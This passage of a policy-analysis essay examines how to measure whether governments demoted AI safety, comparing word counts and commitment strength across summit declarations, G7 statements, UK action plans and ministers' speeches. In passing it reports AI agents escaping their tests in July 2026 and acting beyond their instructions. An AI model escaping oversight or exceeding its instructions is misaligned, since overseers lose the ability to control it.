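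- in a list of subjects for "global reflection", along with sustainable development, innovation, gender equality, consumer protection and several others
- in a sentence that makes the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety"
- in the name of the Bletchley summit
- in praise for the progress that the earlier summits had made in cooperation on AI safety

Caroli's claim was about the concept, though, and the statement supports it fairly well. Two of the four hits refer to earlier summits, and a third is an item in a list. The fourth is stronger because it makes safety a condition of everything else, but its phrase, "trust and safety", is also the usual name for internet companies' teams that handle abuse and harmful content. The only risks the statement mentions are those "to information integrity", and its next promise is to continue work on transparency. Signatories did make "safe,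 secure and trustworthy" AI one of six priorities, but none of the actions listed under "To deliver on these priorities" involves testing or controlling advanced models.

The words "safety", "safe" and "risk" no longer appear in the New Delhi declaration. The version published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has a part headed "Secure and Trusted AI", with three uses of "secure" or "security" beneath the heading. The counts are weak evidence that these words replaced "safety" and "safe". Between Paris and New Delhi, uses of "secure" and "security" rose by one, while uses of "safety" and "safe" fell by a combined six.

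One sentence in the New Delhi text closely resembles one in the Bletchley text. At Bletchley, the signatories affirmed that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks" was "especially urgent". At New Delhi, they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" remained "important". The Indian drafters may not have worked from the Bletchley text, but their sentence is weaker. It refers to "aspects" rather than "risks" and doesn't call the work urgent, and the surrounding text doesn't explain what the aspects are. Security could cover misuse, but it is hard to see how it would cover an AI system that departs from its makers' intentions.

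Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary from another Washington think tank, is more generous. Its writers, who took part in the summit, thought that safety "still played a part in New Delhi discussions". They cited the declaration's line about "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", panels on testing, and the presentation of the latest International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that grew out of the Bletchley summit. The panels and the report are good evidence that people at the summit were still working on safety, but they don't tell us about the declaration itself. Brookings also describes the summit as the end point of a move from safety towards the spread of AI.

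The word "adoption" rose most clearly. The single hits at Seoul and Paris are both false positives that refer to the United Nations General Assembly adopting a text. Six of the seven hits at New Delhi are about countries, regions or sectors taking up AI. The seventh, in the part on security, is about adopting technical solutions.

### What changed between draft and final text

Diplomats can weaken a promise without changing any of the words an analyst counts. Hersey (2025) compared the final statement of the Paris summit with an early draft in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, a report from the summit for the regulatory news service MLex. In a passage on the voluntary commitments made at the two earlier summits, the draft read "We committed to a clear monitoring of the progress achieved", which became "We note the voluntary commitments launched there"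 in the final version. Neither clause contains "safety" or "risk", so dropping the promise to check on companies does not change the count.

The weaker wording was in place well before the summit opened. *Leaked*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, reproduced a full draft dated 30 January 2025 that already used "note". The text dated 7 February in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) used it too. According to the Council's *End of written procedure* (2025), EU member states finished voting to approve the statement at 19:09 on 6 February, four days before the summit began.

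These dates rule out the popular explanation that JD Vance's speech against excessive regulation pushed safety out of the Paris statement, because he gave it after the drafters had finished. The drafters may have been trying to anticipate American objections, but if so they failed. Transformer predicted that the leaked draft's language on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability would put off the Trump administration, and CSIS later reported objections to much the same passages. The host's views are a likelier influence. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks from AI as "science fiction".

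"Safety" appears four times in the January draft, in the Council's version and in the final text, although the wording around it changed. The January draft has a sentence taking note of discussions in other international forums. The Council's version instead has one about mapping existing areas of AI governance, and the final text has the January sentence again. The Council's version and Digital Watch's copy, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), also carry a note limiting the statement to civil uses of AI, which it describes as the approach of previous summits. The Canadian copy lacks this note, so someone who read only that copy might mistake the silence on military AI for a change of policy.

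The Paris statement's omission of risk thresholds may matter more than any of these edits. At Seoul, as Transformer recalled, governments had agreed to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would become severe, and aimed to develop proposals before the Paris summit. The Seoul leaders' declaration did not include this agreement either, so a comparison of the four leaders' texts shows neither the agreement nor its later disappearance.

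The New Delhi declaration was also settled early. A revised draft dated 10 February 2026, nine days before the leaders met, was circulated as the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026). It is almost identical to the final declaration and does not contain the words "safety", "safe" or "risk". It does not show whether any government had asked for those words and been refused, though an earlier draft might.

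The wording of the commitments also weakened. The Bletchley signatories wrote four times that they "resolve" to do something, while the New Delhi signatories wrote six times that they "take note of" something. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi declaration, once in the Paris declaration, and not at all in those from Bletchley and Seoul. The weakening extends beyond safety, since the New Delhi signatories promised as little on access to computing power, one of the summit's main themes, as they did on security.

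### Annexes and side texts

A corpus of leaders' declarations is a reasonable choice, but it favours some summits over others. The clearest case is the annex to the Seoul Declaration, which the British government published separately as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The word "safety" accounts for 14 of its 431 words.

| | Words | "Safety" per 1,000 | "Safety" outside names per 1,000 | "Risk" per 1,000 |
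|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1,135 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 15.9 |
| Seoul Declaration | 682 | 11.7 | 7.3 | 5.9 |
| Seoul Declaration with annex | 1,113 | 19.8 | 13.5 | 4.5 |

With the annex included, safety language nearly doubles between Bletchley and Seoul, and it rises even when the names are left out. There is a good case for including the annex, since the leaders welcomed it in the declaration and described it as annexed. But including it makes the use of "risk" fall further, because the annex is about building a science of safety and hardly mentions what might go wrong. An analyst could therefore use the same two summits to report either a large rise in attention to safety or a large fall in attention to danger.

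Adding only the Seoul annex would also bias the comparison against Bletchley, which had side texts too, including a summary by the British chair and the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which recorded the outcome of a smaller session with leaders and companies. The governments in that session were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the US and the EU, and the same eleven parties signed the Seoul Declaration six months later. Because Seoul's membership matches the small session more closely than the full Bletchley meeting, a careful study would also compare the Seoul texts with those from that session.

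It is probably safest to publish the leaders-only count first, then a second count that includes every text the leaders formally adopted or annexed. The fall in safety language at Paris and New Delhi appears in both counts. The comparison between the first two summits changes with the count used, so it is not a sound basis for a claim.

### Who signed

The number of signatories fell from 29 at Bletchley to 11 at Seoul, then grew to nearly 90 at New Delhi. The totals for the last two summits, Paris and New Delhi, vary by source. The Canadian copy of the Paris statement lists 60 parties, and CSIS counted 61. Digital Watch's list has 73 numbered entries, but it includes Estonia twice, leaves out Cambodia and adds bodies such as the research institute INRIA and the company Hugging Face. The Indian embassy lists 89 endorsers of the New Delhi declaration, while Brookings wrote that the US had joined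 91 others.

A larger and more varied group might well care less about the dangers of frontier models, which a few rich countries build, and more about getting access to AI. The decline in "safety" would then reflect a change in the group's membership. Brookings gives this view some support by attributing the shift in focus to much of the world's desire to take part in AI and fear of being shut out.

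It cannot be the whole explanation, however. Of the 29 original Bletchley parties, all but Nigeria and Türkiye are on the embassy's list for New Delhi. Nine parties endorsed all four declarations: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. They accepted a text that used "safety" twelve times in 2023 and one that did not use it at all in 2026.

A government that signs a joint declaration has decided that signing is better than staying out, but it may have asked for stronger language and failed to get it. At the G7 digital ministers' meeting of May 2026, the energy impact of AI was a sticking point with the United States, according to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026), and the ministers ended up mentioning it only in terms of energy consumption. A researcher relying on a word count would attribute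 that narrow wording equally to all seven countries.

Britain's choices show most clearly why a government's priorities shouldn't be inferred from which declarations it signs. Britain and the US both refused the Paris statement, which uses "safety" four times, and endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which doesn't use it at all. Judged by word counts alone, those choices would suggest that both governments wanted less safety language. That fits the Trump administration's public position but not Britain's complaint about national security. Britain also objected that the Paris statement did not offer enough "practical clarity on global governance", as CSIS recorded. Before Britain's decision, Herbie Bradley, who used to work at its AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft contained nothing concrete on technical research or government testing, and that Britain should strongly consider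 declining if the US did.

The New Delhi text may have appealed to the US because it required so little. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, used the summit to "totally reject" global governance of AI. Brookings suggests that the American endorsement might nonetheless show some openness to voluntary cooperation. On that view, the soft verbs helped to bring the US back, and leaving out safety language could have been another concession. The published drafts do not show whether anyone dropped that language in exchange for US support.

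Hosts also largely control the subject. The New Delhi declaration follows seven themes that India chose, only one of which, trustworthy AI, had an obvious place for safety. CSIS reads France's choice of "action" over "safety" in its summit's name as a deliberate move towards optimism and adoption. So the four declarations are good evidence of what the hosts wanted their summits to be about and what other governments would accept, but much weaker evidence of any one government's priorities at home.

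### The G7 in 2025 and 2026

The G7 is a useful check because its membership is fixed, although its host changes. In June 2025, under Canada's presidency, the G7 leaders issued a statement called "AI for Prosperity" (G7, 2025). A search of the full text, including the annex, confirms Kraus's observation that the word "safety" is absent. "Safe" appears once, in the title of a 2024 action plan, and "risks" appears once, referring to the danger that developing countries will be excluded from AI. Outside the annex, forms of "adopt" appear 14 times. "Security" appears three times, in "national security", "job security" and "energy security", none of which concerns making AI systems secure.

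A year later, at Evian in France, the group said little about AI as a separate subject. Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, listed nine statements that the leaders had adopted unanimously, on subjects from cancer to migrant smuggling, and none was devoted to AI. The closest equivalents are two paragraphs in other documents, and both show how a simple count can mislead.

The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) uses the word "safety" only once, in "social safety nets". A search for the word would therefore miss the passage on AI, in which the leaders cite the rapid advance of frontier models and ask finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the "potential risks" along with the opportunities. They also ask a group of cyber experts to share information about recent developments in those models. The passage is modest,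 but it goes further on the dangers of advanced AI than anything in the 2025 statement.

The other document, which the Prime Minister of Canada also published, is a call on protecting minors online. It uses "safety" six times, always about children. A narrow definition of AI safety excludes all six uses. A broad definition includes three, which concern chatbots that could undermine children's wellbeing, safety settings for such chatbots, and tests of how AI models affect minors. The word "safety" therefore returned at the G7 in 2026 mainly through child protection. G7 digital ministers had already agreed on principles for children's online safety in May, which Digital Watch's *G7 agrees on the first common principles on protecting children online* linked to wider commitments on "safe, trustworthy and open AI".

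Passages like these are easy to quote out of context. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, cites the leaders' support for "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models as an example of general cooperation on AI. The phrase comes from the call on minors, where the evaluations are meant to measure the effect on minors' safety.

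Bitter, who belongs to a University of Toronto research group that tracks G7 promises, also offers a count of commitments as an alternative to counting words. Digital matters made up 47% of the commitments in the leaders' 2025 declarations. The share fell in 2026, but Bitter judges the later commitments to be more substantial and attributes the lower share largely to the number of promises on other subjects. A commitment is a better unit than a word because someone has to decide that a sentence promises something before counting it. But the share, like any proportion, can fall when nothing about AI has changed.

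In private, the leaders seem to have gone well beyond what they signed. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them for a working session on the last day, five days after the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds. Macron told reporters afterwards that frontier models needed better regulation, to keep them away from authoritarian regimes and people who might threaten cybersecurity, and announced a ministers' meeting for September. Concern among G7 leaders was therefore already rising before OpenAI's agents broke out of their tests in July, the incident usually credited with causing it, although the leaders were mostly worried about who could get hold of the models.

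### The Paris Call of November 2026

"Safety" returned to the title of an international AI text on 9 November 2026, and France was again the host. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as the first signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, also signed, as did four civil society organisations. The Call remained open to other signatories.

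The Call's signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They singled out dangerous misuse, including in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risks of "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". The Bletchley signatories had put these two dangers first, but neither appears in the Paris statement of 2025 or the New Delhi declaration. But the Call opens by describing AI as an unprecedented driver of progress, and its stated ambition is to lay the foundations for "safe adoption", which combines the 2023 language of safety with the 2026 language of adoption.

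*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that companies also promised shutdown mechanisms, but that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call was too weak. Experts made similar objections to the 2025 Paris statement, although the Call contains far more about safety.

Anyone counting the words of the Paris text must first choose a version, because the published copies differ. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification" among the areas that need immediate results. The Canadian version omits verification, which means checking that others have done what they promised, so the difference is substantive. The titles also differ. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) calls the document a declaration, and the French title has only "sécurité" where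 the English has "safety and security".

Emmanuel Macron was the host both times, so a change of host cannot explain the change in emphasis between the two Paris texts over those 21 months. But about sixty parties had to agree on the first text, while the second needed only the agreement of those who wanted to sign a call for safety. Of the nine parties that endorsed all four summit declarations, only Canada and France were on the first list for the Call. Britain and the US were absent from it. The Call is therefore good evidence that the French government had changed how it presented AI, but it does not show whether a text on safety could still win the support of ninety governments, or even of the G20, where Britain plans to seek a compact on AI in 2027.

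## National AI strategies and action plans

A government doesn't have to satisfy other countries when it writes its national AI strategy, so the wording is better evidence of its own priorities than a summit declaration. Britain has published several such documents since 2023, for quite different purposes. The white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) set out the approach of Rishi Sunak's Conservative government. In January 2025 Labour published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), in which the entrepreneur Matt Clifford made 50 recommendations. Ministers accepted nearly all of them the same day in *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025). *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026) reported on progress.

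### Counting the Action Plan and its sequels

The counts below follow the rule used for the summit declarations and include forewords. Lengths are approximate. The count of "growth" excludes proper names, mainly AI Growth Zones (areas where the government eases planning and power supply for data centres). Including these names would more than double the total for the 2026 report.

| | Plan, Jan 2025 | Response, Jan 2025 | One Year On, Jan 2026 |
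|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 8,000 | 5,000 | 3,900 |
| "Safety" | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| Rate per 1,000 words | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| "Safety" outside the institute's name | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Rate per 1,000 words | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| "Growth" outside proper names | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| Rate per 1,000 words | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

All the hits for "safety" are about AI. On these figures, the rate of "safety" halved between the plan and the 2026 report while the rate of "growth" rose by about half, but both changes are weaker than they appear.

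The fall in "safety" is largely due to the renaming of the AI Safety Institute. Clifford named the institute three times in the plan. The 2026 report also refers to it three times, as the AI Security Institute or, once, as "a world-leading AI security institute". If the institute had kept its old name, the report would have six hits and a rate of 1.5, almost the same as the plan's. If references to the institute are excluded, the rate still falls, from 1.3 to 0.8, but two more uses of "safety" in the 2026 report would have closed the gap.

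The institute's share of the text doubled between the plan and the UK government's 2026 report, while the rate of the word "safety" halved. Clifford's recommendation about the institute and the report's passage on its work are both 116 words long, but the report is half the length of the plan.

Ministers use the word "growth" far more often in forewords than officials do in the chapters that follow. Forewords make up about a quarter of the 2026 report but only about a twentieth of the plan. The word's frequency in forewords hardly changed, at between 4 and 5 uses per 1,000 words in both years, and elsewhere it rose only from 1.7 to 2.1. Most of the apparent surge comes from the 2026 report being short and having two forewords.

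### Why the 2023 white paper is a poor baseline

The white paper is roughly 30,000 words long, including its notes and annexes, and much of it is technical. Its foreword and executive summary are the closest match for the foreword and opening chapter of Clifford's plan, since both are written to give a busy reader the most important points.

| | White paper, foreword and summary | Plan, foreword and opening chapter |
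|---|---|---|
| Words | 2,700 | 1,250 |
| "Safety" | 1 | 4 |
| Rate per 1,000 words | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| "Risk" and its forms | 20 | 3 |
| Rate per 1,000 words | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| "Growth" | 2 | 4 |
| Rate per 1,000 words | 0.7 | 3.2 |

Counting only "safety" would show the word becoming eight times as common between March 2023 and January 2025, the opposite of the usual account. The only hit in the March 2023 white paper is in the name of a principle for regulators, "Safety, security and robustness". The white paper predates the Bletchley summit, which made "AI safety" a stock phrase in government, and uses "risk" for the dangers of AI.

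In the opening pages of the plan, by contrast, none of the three uses of "risk" refers to danger from AI. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, warned that Britain "risks falling behind" the US and China, and Clifford weighed the risks of investing too little against the risks of investing too much. The word appears nine times in the whole plan, and only one use is plainly about harm from AI in general. That passage says the government must protect citizens from "the most significant risks" presented by AI.

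That contrast is weaker evidence of demotion than it looks, because it may reflect the documents' different subjects as well as a change of priorities. The white paper was about how to regulate AI, while Kyle commissioned Clifford to write a plan for AI opportunities, and much of that plan concerns data centres, skills and procurement. ITPro's *Public sector improvements, infrastructure investment, and AI pothole repairs* called the new policy less cautious than the previous government's, which may be right, but comparing the two documents can't establish it.

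Ministers choose which documents to commission, and Kyle wrote that ordering the plan was one of "my first acts". If an analyst adjusts for the purpose of each document, the adjustment removes that choice from the evidence. It is better to record separately which kinds of document a government chose to publish and how its language changed within each kind.

The comparable successor to the UK's AI regulation white paper is *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation: government response to consultation*, published in February 2024. In it, the Conservative government praised its new AI Safety Institute as the first government-backed body of its kind. Labour promised in January 2025 to "set out its approach on AI regulation", but the progress report of January 2026 mentions no such paper. This absence may be better evidence of how the government ranks safety than any word rate, and counting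 published documents would not reveal it.

### Counting a whole year's output

The alternative is to count everything a government published on AI in a year. For Britain in 2026, that would include a lot of industrial policy. The UK government published its *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) and an update to its *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* (2026) in June. UKRI, the public research funder, adopted a strategy with six priorities, one of which is "championing responsible and trustworthy AI". If an analyst combines these texts by pooling all the words, the longest document dominates. Averaging the documents' rates instead gives a press release the same weight as a strategy, so it makes sense to publish both results.

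Counting a single word can also be a very poor measure of demotion. On 24 July 2026, two days after news broke of the OpenAI agents' escape, Andy Burnham's new government announced an AI Taskforce in the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). The Taskforce would direct the government's AI strategy, with a remit to transform public services and unlock growth. The announcement contains neither "safety" nor "risk", although it moved responsibility for the AI Security Institute to the centre of government.

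*Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister's 12 October update to Parliament, described tests of models before release, agents acting "beyond their instructions" and the need to protect against loss of control. The word "risk" appears 15 times in about 1,100 words, or about 14 times per 1,000, which is not far below the rate in the Bletchley Declaration. The word "safety" never appears. A count of "safety" would therefore give this statement the same score of zero as the July announcement, which is about growth, even though the October statement is almost entirely about danger.

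Twelve days later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out the nearest thing to a new national plan. Its list of investments begins with "AI Security", ahead of support for British firms, and the AI Security section doesn't contain the word "safety" either. The section's measures, including £120 million more for the institute, deal with biological threats, cyber attacks and model testing.

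The Treasury argued for these measures partly on the grounds that Britain would realise the economic opportunities of AI only if infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand the threats. Michelle Donelan, Kyle's Conservative predecessor, had reasoned similarly before Labour's plan, warning in the white paper's foreword that without public trust "we will miss out on many of the benefits". The progress report of January 2026 calls safe and trusted AI "a precondition for growth". Coding such passages as evidence that growth outranks safety would not show a change beginning in 2025, because the same coding would apply to the foreword from 2023.

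### Two recommendations in fifty

According to press coverage, two of the 50 recommendations in Clifford's plan, or 4%, were about safety. A strict reading of the UK government's text supports this count. Recommendation 23 is to keep supporting and expanding the AI Safety Institute. Recommendation 29 is to support AI assurance, meaning ways of checking that systems work as intended, and it includes more grants for safety research. Recommendation 29 is only partly about safety, since its stated aim is to "increase trust and adoption".

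A looser reading also counts recommendation 26, which would have departments steer regulators towards "safe AI innovation", and recommendation 5, which deals partly with the security of AI infrastructure. That brings the total to four, or 8%. Recommendation 20 names the AI Safety Institute, but only as an example of successful recruitment, so a keyword search would wrongly include it.

The safety share depends on how Clifford divided the material into recommendations. Twelve recommendations cover the three stages by which government should find, pilot and scale up AI tools. With one for each stage instead, the plan would have 41 recommendations and the safety share would be 5%. The recommendations also vary widely in scope. Number 23 covers both the future of a national institute and the need for clarity on how to regulate frontier models, while number 9 is about guidelines for releasing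 datasets.

The white paper has no list of recommendations to compare with the plan's 50. One of its five principles is about safety, but that 20% isn't comparable because the principles are for regulators to interpret, while the recommendations are proposals for the government to carry out. The figure of two in 50 therefore describes how much of the plan was about safety in January 2025, but can't show that the share had fallen.

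### From "explore" to a dated and funded action

A better use of such lists is to code how firmly the government committed itself. An analyst can build a scale from differences in the verbs, dates and money. The government's formal answers are too similar to help, since 47 of the 50 are "Agree", two are "Partially agree", and one only reports that a consultation has begun.

| Level | What the government promises | British example |
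|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; it notes or praises | Britain has "a world-leading infrastructure for AI safety" |
| 1 | To think about acting | It will "explore other options for growing the domestic AI safety market" |
| 2 | To consult or to publish a plan | It will "consult on proposed legislation" for the most powerful models |
| 3 | To act, with no date or sum | It will "procure smartly from the AI ecosystem" |
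| 4 | To act, with a date or a sum | It will expand its AI fellowships by 2026/2027 |
| 5 | To act, with both | It will launch the next phase of the Sovereign AI Unit in April 2026, with up to £500 million |

The last example comes from the 2026 report and the others from the UK government's response of January 2025.

The answer to recommendation 23 contains promises at several levels. The government would confirm the institute's funding at the coming spending reviews (level 4) and consult on legislation (level 2). It also "intends" to give the institute a basis in statute, which one coder might put at level 1 and another at level 3, so the codebook needs a rule for that verb. The coder also has to decide whether to code an answer by its strongest promise or code each promise separately. Separate coding is better here, because funding a body and legislating are different acts.

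The government's answer to recommendation 29 is weaker. It would "seek to prioritise" more money for safety research and explore ways to expand the market for safety services, both at level 1. Ministers agreed to act on recommendation 26, which covers guidance to regulators about safe AI, only where departments identified a problem and the law allowed it.

An analyst should code the other answers too before treating this as neglect of safety. At least 17 of the 50 include a promise to explore, consider or scope something, and most of these concern data, skills and procurement. Six answers about the National Data Library, a planned collection of public datasets, are identical. The firmest promises are about computing power, such as starting work on a supercomputing facility and choosing its site and suppliers in 2025.

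Dates also need care, because many entries in the "Delivery timeline" column read "Update in Autumn 2025", which is the date of a progress report, not of delivery. An automatic coder that looked for a season and a year would place these entries a level or two too high.

Coding by strength can also reverse the result of a word count. The white paper contains much more about risk, but the growth plan's companion document was stronger on binding rules. In the white paper, Donelan wrote that, initially, "we do not intend to introduce new legislation". The Conservatives expected to place a legal duty on regulators to have regard to the five principles, but only when parliamentary time allowed and if monitoring showed a need. In the companion document, in January 2025, Labour promised to consult on a law covering frontier models themselves.

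The UK government reported in January 2026 that it had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions. The institute received its funding, but the report doesn't mention the promised legislation or the institute's legal status. Analysts should track each promise separately, because a tally of completed actions can't show that the government delivered the funding for a recommendation but not the legislation.

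On the same scale, the commitments in Narayan's October statement look weaker than its talk of risk suggests. The government was "considering" how a cyber security bill could cover loss of control, and would "explore" how British hardware expertise might help to verify companies' claims about their systems (both level 1). It was still developing plans for responding to incidents with AI agents (level 2). The firmest new commitment was an "urgent extension" of a programme that uses AI to strengthen government cyber defences, after pilots had found and dealt with 1,352 weaknesses in the code of 18 departments. The government was therefore more specific about defending its own systems than about controlling frontier models.

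### The United States and Canada

Comparisons of US documents usually pair Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 with Donald Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Biden's order had "safe, secure, and trustworthy" in its title, and Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term. The plan treats AI as a race to win, and most of it concerns innovation, infrastructure and exports.

Biden's executive order and Trump's plan also differ in purpose and legal form, which confounds the comparison. Biden's order instructed agencies to act and set deadlines for many of the tasks. It also invoked the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models report the results of their safety tests. Trump's plan lists "recommended policy actions", generally without deadlines, so it would score lower for strength on almost any subject, including growth. Biden's order is more comparable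 with Trump's January 2025 order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, which commissioned the plan.

Much of the plan's work on risk is not labeled "safety". The plan recommends research on interpretability (understanding how models reach their outputs), control and robustness, as well as testing frontier models for national security risks, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and preparing for AI incidents. All of this would count as AI safety in the narrow sense, so any dictionary used to measure safety language in American documents should include "national security" and "evaluation". In the broad sense, the plan is a clear retreat from safety, since it calls for removing references to misinformation and diversity from the government's main guidance on AI risk.

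Officials in Washington still used different vocabularies in 2026. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*, a Democratic and a Republican senator called for a comprehensive approach to "AI safety" and cyber threats. One of the officials they wrote to chairs a White House Task Force for Super Intelligence. An analyst who identified American safety bodies by the word "safety" in their names would miss both that task force and CAISI.

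Canada published a national AI strategy in June 2026, and critics complained that it lacked detail on safety. Counting uses of the word "safety" would not test this complaint, because a strategy can mention safety often while its commitments stay at level 0 or 1 for strength. The critics would be right if few of the strategy's safety promises named a responsible body, a date or a sum of money, while most of its promises on AI adoption did.

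### African strategies read in full

Many governments have too few documents for automatic methods to work. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, considered such methods for African governments but rejected them because the texts were few and varied widely in length, type and language. They instead read every document in full, covering 35 speeches, press releases and statements from 2023 to 2026, along with national strategies or policy frameworks and the African Union's strategy.

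They coded the strategies on four dimensions:

- tone, which could be enthusiastic, instrumental (AI as a tool to manage) or cautious
- the emphasis on economic development
- the prominence of safety and risk
- the depth of the framework, meaning how specific it is about implementation, monitoring and enforcement

They divided safety risks into "proximate" ones, such as disinformation, biased algorithms and surveillance, and "structural" ones, such as the concentration of power and advanced systems that pursue the wrong goals.

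| Safety rating of strategy | Countries |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium-high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

The African Union's strategy also rated medium-high. Every strategy scored high on development, and all but Mauritania's had a "substantive" framework, so two of the four dimensions barely distinguish between countries. Iluobe and Selvan conclude that African governments pay close attention to opportunities and comparatively little to safety, and that their strategies largely omit structural risks.

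The second finding is better supported, though it depends on which risks count as proximate. The paper lists Kenya among the countries concerned mainly with proximate risks, but reports that Kenya's strategy treats "platform power" as a problem, which sounds like concentration of power. The broader finding fits less well with the paper's own ratings, since seven of the 13 countries scored medium or higher on safety.

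Other inconsistencies make the individual ratings hard to rely on. The number of countries with strategies is twelve in the introduction but thirteen in the method section and the table. The discussion groups Ethiopia with the countries that focus on adoption, but the table rates its strategy medium-high on safety, above South Africa's. The discussion also places Nigeria in the middle, although Nigeria's strategy has the top rating. It may be mixing the ratings for strategies with those for speeches, where Ethiopia rates low and Nigeria medium. Iluobe and Selvan don't define the boundary between "medium-high" and "high", say how many people coded each document, or report any measure of agreement between coders.

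Their most useful warning is about "abundance bias". National strategies often contain visionary language that goes beyond what a state can carry out soon, so a high safety rating describes the text and not the government's capacity. Their ratings offer some support for this. Of the nine countries rated on both their strategies and their speeches and statements, four (Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda) rate lower on safety in the speeches and statements, four rate the same, and only South Africa rates higher. Leaders may leave out safety language that officials and outside advisers put into the strategies, although speeches to investors would produce the same pattern.

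A low rating can also have more than one explanation. Iluobe and Selvan consider the argument that poor countries sensibly put electricity, health and schools before AI safety, but find it incomplete because disinformation and the misuse of surveillance already cause harm in Africa. They add that technology companies help decide which issues governments treat as urgent. Neither explanation implies that governments demoted safety. The study covers these governments in only one period, with no earlier strategies for comparison, and most of them had never put safety first.

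## Ministers' speeches and parliamentary debates

Ministers speak about AI far more often than their governments publish strategies, so speeches are better for dating a change in language. But what ministers say depends heavily on the audience, recent events and who chose the subject, and researchers who ignore these factors in their counts can mistake a change of audience for a change of policy.

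### Collecting speeches from GOV.UK and Hansard

Departments use GOV.UK, the government's website, to publish the speeches ministers give outside Parliament. Hansard records what ministers say in debates. To search either source, an analyst needs a dated list of ministers, because their titles and departments change. In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan was a junior minister in the science department. By February 2026 GOV.UK listed him as Minister for AI and Online Safety. That title produces a false hit for "safety" on every page where it appears.

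*House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that Andy Burnham's new government disbanded the science department in July 2026, which prompted an urgent question in the House of Lords. Narayan became the country's first dedicated AI minister, according to the University of Salford's *Andy Burnham appoints UK's first dedicated AI Minister* (2026). GOV.UK files Narayan's speech of 12 October under the Cabinet Office and a new business department. Anyone who collected speeches only from the science department would wrongly conclude that ministers had stopped talking about AI that summer.

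GOV.UK's document types can also mislead. Burnham made his main statement on AI on 30 November 2026 to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of Commons select committees. The Prime Minister's Office published an account of it, mostly in press officers' words, as a "news story". GOV.UK classes his letter to the committee that day, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026), as "correspondence". His spoken words are on Parliament's website, in the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026). A search of GOV.UK for "speeches" would find none of the three. It would also miss an article in *The Times* in which, as Narayan told another committee in September, he had set out the government's approach to AI regulation.

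Other texts appear twice. On 13 January 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, made a written statement to the Commons, published as UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). A minister repeated Kyle's text in the Lords the same day. Each version has its own reference number, so software that removes duplicates by number will keep both.

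### Counting words, remarks or debates

The analyst also has to choose what to count as one mention. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical survey of the field, counts each remark that mentions AI as one, however often the speaker repeats the term. This stops one repetitive speaker from dominating the total and partly corrects for the way words cluster within a text.

Narayan's reply to a Commons debate on 10 December 2025 shows how much the count depends on the unit used. He said "safety" eight times. Two other MPs interrupted him, so the record divides his reply into three contributions, each of which contains the word. His reply therefore counts as eight by words, three by contributions and one by debates. In the middle contribution, "safety" appears only in the name of the Online Safety Act, so excluding names would change the counts to six, two and one.

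The AI Index's rule suits its purpose of measuring how widely legislators discuss AI, but it is less suitable for measuring emphasis. Rishi Sunak used "safety" nine times in a speech on AI in October 2023, and Keir Starmer used it four times in a speech of almost the same length in January 2025. Each speech would score one under the rule. For a study of demotion, it seems best to publish both the share of remarks that mention safety and the number of mentions per 1,000 words.

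### What official transcripts leave out

The GOV.UK transcript of Narayan's October speech is incomplete, although the site describes it as "exactly as it was delivered". After a passage about the need for expert public institutions, "[POLITICAL]" replaces some of Narayan's words. Civil servants may not publish party-political material at public expense, so they cut such passages and leave a marker.

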